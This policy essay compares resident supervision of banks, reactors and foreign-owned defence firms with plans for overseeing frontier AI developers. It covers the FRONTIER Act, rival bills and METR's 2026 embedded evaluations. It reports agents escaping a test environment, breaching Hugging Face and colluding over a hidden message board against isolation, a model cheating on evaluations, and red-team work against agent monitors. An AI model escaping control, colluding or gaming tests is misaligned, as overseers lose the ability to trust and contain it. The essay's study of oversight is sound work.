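A clearing house steps between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and guarantees the deal to both. If it failed, many firms at once could miss out on money they were counting on. A large payment system poses a similar danger, because a firm that does not receive its money may be unable to pay others. Both can be far more important than their assets suggest, so the size thresholds regulators use for banks would not reliably identify them.

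Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets a council of federal regulators designate firms that run payment, clearing or settlement systems as systemically important. The council considers the value of the transactions a firm handles, its links with other firms and the damage its failure would do. It designated eight firms in 2012. The Federal Reserve supervises some of them, and the federal securities and derivatives regulators supervise the others.

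The regulator must examine a designated firm at least once a year but does not have to place resident examiners there. The Act does not depend on surprise visits. It also does not require examiners to hold security clearances, since the secrets are mostly commercial.

The main change is that the regulator is involved before the firm makes important decisions. A designated firm must give advance notice of any change to its rules or operations that could materially affect its risks, and the regulator can object. In an emergency, the firm can act first and explain afterwards. JPMorgan's investment office made a major change to its risk model before its 2012 losses. A designated clearing house would have to notify its regulator and wait before making a change like that.

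Having the regulator review changes before they take effect is a sensible precaution for a firm whose mistakes could spread through the financial system in hours, but it may delay useful improvements. The regulator also has to understand each change well enough to know when to object, which is difficult for people who see the firm mainly at its annual examination.

The Federal Reserve can join another agency's examination of a designated firm and recommend enforcement action. If that agency refuses, the Fed can take the matter to the council. This gives some protection against capture, because a regulator that has become too friendly with a clearing house must still answer to more independent regulators.

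Regulators can order a designated firm to change its practices, and they can remove its managers. Closing the firm would be much harder, because that could cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. The Act therefore also allows the Fed to lend to a designated firm in an emergency. The state is more likely to step in to keep a clearing house running than to punish it.

### Directors whom the government approves

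An American company needs a government clearance for itself as well as for its staff before it can work on classified contracts. A foreign owner could use its control of the company to obtain secrets or interfere with the work, so the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, requires the company to limit the owner's influence.

When a company that holds American defence secrets has a foreign investor, the safeguards required by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) depend largely on how much control the investor has. If the investor has only a small stake and no right to choose a director, a formal board resolution may be enough. For a company under foreign control, DCSA may accept a special security agreement. The owner keeps some seats on the board, but the company must also have outside directors, approved by DCSA, who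 are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, runs its American subsidiary under such an agreement.

A proxy agreement goes further. The foreign owner hands its voting rights to American citizens who hold security clearances, again with the government's approval, and they run the company largely independently. The owner still receives the profits and keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business.

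The outside directors and the company's cleared managers sit on a board committee that oversees security. They check, for example, whether visits and messages between the company and its owner follow the agreed rules. The outside directors can vote on a decision, whereas an embedded supervisor can usually only report on it or object to it. The company pays these directors, who are not government officers and have duties to the business as well as to the government. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA faced a similar conflict, although outside directors do not depend on the company for their careers.

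A foreign-owned company must normally have its agreement in place before it can receive a clearance, and a cleared company must tell DCSA when it enters serious negotiations with a foreign buyer. DCSA can therefore set its conditions before the new owner takes control. The directors then attend board meetings throughout the year, and DCSA staff visit for security reviews, usually with notice, though they can arrive unannounced.

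The government can step in mainly because it is the customer. DCSA can suspend or withdraw the company's clearance, which cuts it off from new classified work, but it cannot simply take over the business. The threat is strongest when another company could do the same work. If the foreign-owned company is the only supplier of a part the military needs, both sides know that withdrawing the clearance would also hurt the government.

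## AI developers since 2023

As of December 2026, no American or European regulator appears to have assigned a full-time officer to a frontier AI developer. Governments test some models by agreement, and a few laws let them demand information. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has argued that governments should supervise these companies roughly as they supervise large banks and nuclear plants.

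The early proposals were general. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were building, and a way to make developers comply. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and after its release it is hard to prevent misuse or stop the abilities from spreading, so regulators need to see a model before it is released.

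Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, considered how specific the law should be. A specific rule, such as a requirement to test every model with a named protocol, is easy to enforce, but it can soon go out of date, and a company can comply without becoming safer. A principle, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, lasts longer but is harder to enforce, because someone has to judge what it means in each case. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and adding rules over time. This oversight could mean basing supervisors in the developer's office, although data access and frequent visits might be enough.

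Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but also that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules for it. Both can be true, since a person may recognise a careless test without knowing how to design a good one. But a regulator who knows very little will do both badly, so the proposal depends on Schuett and colleagues' other recommendation, that governments urgently build up expertise.

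### What AI supervisors would do

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for supervision, which he defines as oversight by officials who have powers to gather information and wide discretion. He acknowledges that such officials can hold real power with limited accountability, but argues that they often use it well. He would let them block, delay or reverse the release of a model, or order changes to it. Without such powers, a supervisor who foresaw a disaster could do little to prevent it. In a shorter piece, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, he presents supervision as the approach that might best control the risks without stifling innovation.

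Supervisors of an AI company would mostly want the evidence that its safety team relies on. This includes the reasoning models write out before answering, logs of their output with customers' identities removed, and results from versions of a model without safety training, which companies use to find out what it could do if misused. Supervisors would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They would first check whether the company manages its risks properly, and would repeat a test themselves only if a result looked surprising or important. Bank examiners take a similar approach when deciding how far to trust a bank's internal auditors.

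Supervision of this kind is continuous, but it doesn't require staff to monitor the company around the clock. The team would receive regular data, hold regular meetings, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. Software could monitor some of the data automatically to spot known patterns, but it needs data in a standard form and would miss the odd remark in a meeting that makes an experienced supervisor suspicious. The team would work on a single company for years, because each developer has its own systems, habits and key people.

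Supervisors can do all of this without being based permanently at the company. Supervising an AI developer is more like supervising a bank than a nuclear reactor, since most of what a supervisor needs is in documents, data and conversations. The New York Fed moved its teams from the banks back to its own building, and they kept their access. The main exception is examining a model's internal workings, which should probably happen on the company's premises so that nobody has to send the model weights elsewhere. Supervisors might therefore need a secure room for a few weeks at a time more than a permanent office.

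### How well the conditions hold

Permanent supervision is expensive, and few industries have it. Its supporters argue that frontier AI has the features that justify the cost in nuclear power and banking: few firms, high stakes, fast change and a temptation to game fixed tests. But the existence of a programme in those industries does not prove that it is worth the money. Resident inspection of reactors grew fastest after Three Mile Island, when politicians had reasons to act besides costs and benefits.

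There are few enough frontier AI developers for now that governments could assign a team to each. Perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier, while the New York Fed covered 12 large financial companies in 2014 and the NRC covers more than 50 plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That would suit supervision, because a team can get to know a company but can't be assigned to a use such as medical advice. However, reproducing a given ability tends to get cheaper. If dozens of companies could build what only five can build today, governments could not afford a team for each.

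Supporters have mostly assumed that the stakes are high. Bank failures and reactor accidents have happened, so people can estimate the damage they do, while an AI catastrophe remains a forecast. Incidents in 2026 give that forecast some support. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither case came close to a catastrophe, but both had real victims.

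Those incidents are better evidence for the argument about fast change. One of the OpenAI models was an unreleased internal prototype, so an inspector who came only to check finished models before release would have had no reason to be there. The risk inside developers may grow further as they use their newest models to help build the next ones, since a fault in one model could spread to its successor before any customer has used either. Frontier models change a great deal between inspections, so a fixed timetable suits them poorly.

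Gaming is harder to assess. A company that knows exactly which test its model must pass can prepare the model for that test, and has a financial motive to do so. Financial firms have a long record of finding ways around fixed rules, but nobody has shown that AI companies are especially prone to this. A supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to prepare for, but still depends on the company to sort and summarise most of what it hands over. The OCC's large team at JPMorgan was slow to notice when reports stopped arriving.

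### How many people it would take

The table gives a rough estimate based on staffing at other regulators. It multiplies the number of people who watched one site or company by three to cover three developers, and by six to cover six. No government has published a plan for this kind of staffing.

| Model for the team | People per company | Three developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents at one site | 2 | 6 | 12 |
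| New York Fed in 2014, by hours worked | about 16 | 47 | 95 |
| New York Fed in 2014, average team plus specialists | 22 | 66 | 132 |
| OCC examiners at JPMorgan in 2012 | 65 | 195 | 390 |

The middle rows seem the most realistic. Two people could not follow the work of a frontier developer without a large office behind them, and JPMorgan has many more employees and businesses than any AI developer. But banks have decades of accounting rules and standard reports that AI companies lack, so a supervisor of AI companies would need more time to understand each thing it saw.

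Finding 132 supervisors who understand frontier models and are willing to work for the government would be harder than funding them. A draft bill from June 2026 authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the US office that evaluates AI models, according to Rep. Trahan's office. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, including overheads, the 132 supervisors would cost about $53 million. To make recruitment easier, the draft also let CAISI pay critical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

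### Where the comparison with banks and reactors is weak

NRC inspectors can give a broken pump a colour-coded severity rating because engineers can estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a missing safeguard at an AI developer. This is a reason to prefer judgment over detailed rules, as supporters of supervision argue, but judgment without a measure is hard for anyone else to check. If a supervisor decides that a developer's tests are good enough, an outsider will struggle to tell whether the supervisor was well informed or lenient. Supervisors who lack a measure of risk may also drift towards checking documents, as the FAA did at Boeing, because a missing form is clearly a fault.

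Wills argues that permanent teams would build expertise inside government. Permanent teams at banks have done this, but slowly. The new team at Silicon Valley Bank took 18 months to issue its first ratings, and an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that time.

Regulatory capture could be worse at AI developers than in banking. Wills suggests safeguards that bank regulators already know: moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, having them work away from the company's offices, requiring them to wait several years before joining a supervised firm, comparing firms, having agencies overlap, bringing in outside reviewers, hiring people with different outlooks and appointing someone to argue the other side. Some of these would have drawbacks because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A waiting period that covered every developer, for example,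 would shut an expert out of much of the profession, so fewer experts would apply. Overlap between agencies is better tested, since American banks received stricter ratings when a second agency took its turn examining them.

Wills also warns of mission creep. Once officials have access to a developer, other parts of government may want them to look into privacy, discrimination or jobs. These are real concerns, but a team of 20 that covers all of them will have less time for the catastrophic risks that justified its access. Other agencies and laws could handle those issues, though politicians may be tempted to use the existing team. The supervisors' access would also give thieves another way to reach the model weights.

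### China's police offices

Opponents of putting officials inside AI companies can cite China as an example of what may happen when the officials' mission is broad from the start. In 2015 China's Ministry of Public Security announced that it would set up police offices inside major internet companies. The ministry wanted officers to catch online crime early, including fraud and the theft of personal data, and to stop the spread of rumours, a term Chinese authorities have applied to political criticism.

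AI developers hold the private conversations of very many people, so an officer stationed at a developer with access to its logs could learn much more than whether a model is safe. The Chinese officers were police in a country that censors the internet, and their job was to watch what users did. An NRC resident also has a free office and can walk around the plant without an escort, but the job is confined to plant safety. The comparison therefore supports limiting what officers may look at more than it supports keeping them out of firms. A law could restrict supervisors to catastrophic risk and bar them from reading conversations that identify a customer, but it would protect people only as long as courts could enforce it against the government.

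### What governments can already do

Governments currently have little access to AI developers at the monitoring stage. The table shows where the main arrangements and proposals would fit among the four stages.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Liaison, with some testing |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary review before release | Liaison, with some testing |
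| EU AI Act | Law | Ad hoc audit |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Reporting, without inspection |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Periodic audit, by private auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Monitoring and both kinds of audit, by private verifiers |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in the US House | Government examination before each release |

The British institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce and, like CAISI, tests models that companies agree to share. Its staff may learn a lot about a model, but the company decides what they see and when. The staff also have no legal standard to test the model against.

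The European Union has firmer powers than CAISI, which has no legal right to examine a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if there are signs of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access. The Commission would use this power on particular occasions, however, and the Act does not assign a team to each developer, so the officials who open an investigation may be examining the company's systems for the first time.

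American states have relied more on what companies publish and report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an outside firm, but neither law puts state staff inside a company.

The US government has acted forcefully with very little access to AI developers. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. The same month, his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the controls' legal basis and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department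 rescinded the controls at the end of the month. The government had found a way to stop a model before it had a regular way to learn about one, though inspectors usually develop these abilities in the opposite order.

In July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The most detailed bill in Congress would also leave much of the daily oversight to private organisations.

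### How the FRONTIER Act would divide the work

That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that it grew out of a 269-page draft that they published in June and then split into 11 bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

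The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Larger developers have more duties, and each group in the table must also meet the duties of the groups above it. Revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

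| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual outside audit |
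| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This restriction makes sense if developers become richer and use more computing power. It would be a mistake if a small company learned to build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, because the department would have to ask Congress to change the law.

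As the think tank FAI points out, the annual audit would check whether a large developer complied with its framework, while a very large developer would also undergo an ongoing assessment in which it had to show that its safety practices were adequate. The added requirement matters because a product can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, as may have happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

A verifier would be a private organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have to let it see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff on request. The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required that. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about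 any faults, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The public would get a redacted copy.

If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have to send another report within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for example to repeat a verifier's tests or investigate an incident. No other American proposal comes as close to combining monitoring, periodic audit and ad hoc audit. But the people inside the company would work for the verifier, and government officials would mostly read what it sent them.

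This division of labour gets around the government's shortage of experts, but it creates a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Verifiers would want the developer to hire them again, though they would not depend on it for their careers as Boeing's representatives did. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and independence from the AI industry, and an annual GAO report on whether verifiers are independent. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. That is a serious penalty, but the evidence needed to impose it may emerge only after something has gone wrong. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or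 serious injury.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than a law could. They might, but they might also compete to be easy to work with, because developers are their customers. Much would depend on how strictly the Under Secretary enforced the licences.

Commerce would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first verifier was licensed and ready, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. If everyone used the full time, the first ongoing assessment might begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

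### Emergency orders and the missing middle

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and criminal charges if it did so wilfully.

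The federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. The provision would give developers a clearer procedure than Anthropic had in June, although officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons.

Below that level, the bill is weaker than it looks. A developer that refused its verifier access or ignored a deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. But after a critical report, the bill mainly requires the developer to describe what it has done or intends to do. It does not directly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though it requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Bank supervisors do most of their work at this level, through letters that demand corrections. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more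 ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Rival plans

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would put government officials in charge of the testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, access to a powerful model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if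 the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about some weapons questions, where the knowledge needed to judge an answer is secret. Under his plan, developers would also not pay their own examiners. But the plan focuses on release, so it would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face breach. The NSA would also start with no familiarity with each model and have only a month or two to understand it. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but if the agency were short-staffed, models would pass by default when time ran out.

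The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but it has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but that it covers only systems a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Supervisors with continuous access would have less need to predict where the next incident would start.

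### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law. OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act on 15 September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two days later Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December.

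After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. Her outline of 19 November would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

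The new version would also require more incident reports, along with disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

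## Outside evaluators placed inside AI developers in 2026

While Congress considered these bills, AI developers began letting private evaluators into their offices by agreement. They turned most often to METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and how people might lose control of them. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it free use of their models.

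Evaluators had usually worked from outside, testing a model shortly before its release. METR saw somewhat more in 2025, when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. According to METR, the company shared internal documents and answered written questions, and key employees gave interviews. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic to attack some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR said the exercise revealed several new weaknesses.

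### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their written reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop.

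METR examined companies rather than individual models, and tentatively planned to do so again in late 2026. This made the exercise similar to a periodic audit, although METR had no official standard for judging the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

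METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although comparison is the main benefit bank supervisors get from examining several banks at once.

An evaluator that works unpaid and at a developer's invitation can still criticize the developer. On 8 May METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the overall risk. Much of the other evidence was confidential. METR had seen some of it, but did not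 review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

### The limits of testing from outside

In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection. METR tried to measure how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) did not consider either figure reliable.

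METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. But a later model might appear to behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection. METR argued that evaluators cannot rule this out by testing a model just before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR published. METR did not change its conclusions in response to their review, but OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Like CAISI's work, it was still liaison with some testing.

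### Two visits to OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher at OpenAI looking for flaws in the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

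OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal where it had made redactions. The examination was by invitation and produced written findings, but it had no schedule or triggering event, so it falls between a periodic and an ad hoc audit.

The second visit, the clearest ad hoc audit of an AI developer so far, was a response to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three stays. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The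 agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked.

The investigators had planned a single two-day stay. OpenAI gave them about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out in draft reports that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided about 1,300 records, covering the vast majority of the agents involved. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could only request more data, which they got because OpenAI was willing to cooperate.

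The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. Many records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They found these agents unreliable and expected that they had missed some of the agents' mistakes.

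Before the work began, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The two organisations agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the company's planned corrections would work.

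Outsiders would most want an ad hoc audit to answer those questions. METR's proposal for investigating such incidents had included finding the cause in the model's training and checking whether the remedy would address it. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. By comparison, an NRC incident team normally has 45 days.

OpenAI could redact anything confidential except a general description of the terms. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. It said this worry had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings. A government investigator would have less reason to worry, because the company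 could not refuse the next investigation.

### The September promises

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do likewise and give evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later described its part of the deal as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

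The accord was voluntary, although The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies therefore still had to work out with each evaluator what that evaluator could see and publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. METR responded publicly with its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access.

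### Three dismissals

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. On 1 October the company said the three had violated its policies by mishandling sensitive information. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside safety organisation, among other things.

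The researchers gave their own account a week later. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang's warning that employees who work closely with outsiders "could be next".

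OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason for the firings.

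Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute, and both accounts may be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to evaluators could still share something he should not. The dismissals could harm the placements whichever account is right, because employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator and will probably say less. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company instead signed a new agreement with METR in November.

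### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, CNA reported. The NRC's access rule gives resident inspectors similar access, but METR has it only by agreement. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

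METR cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for its competitors might leak the architecture, but says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps this team's work separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The separation protects secrets but makes it harder for colleagues outside the team to notice if it grows too close to its host. The New York Fed's bank supervisors, by contrast, met their counterparts from other teams most weeks.

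Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified without revealing the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will describe the scope, access and limitations of the work. These terms are much stronger than those of the OpenAI investigation in August. METR's standing team monitors Anthropic with broad access, and its public reports bring the work closer to an audit.

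METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in the first tier. It reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. These reviews are a small periodic audit, though Anthropic decides whether to publish the results. Anthropic said it might expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

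Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, to test models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A non-profit that refuses payment can meet that condition more easily than part of a large consulting company can. Consultants who help other businesses adopt AI have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers, even if nobody pays them for a particular assessment.

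Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Even the smallest New York Fed team in 2014 had nine people plus specialists. Six is a reasonable number for a trial, but METR will have to leave a great deal unread.

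### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the same week California sued it over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and gave each a particular task.

Apollo studies subversion, its term for models secretly working against their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Like a bank supervisor's targeted examination, the work has a fixed subject and a written result, so it is closer to a periodic audit than to monitoring.

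Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic in almost every respect:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | In place by 15 October 2026 | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims agreed with OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Relevant material on agreed models and periods |
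| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems |
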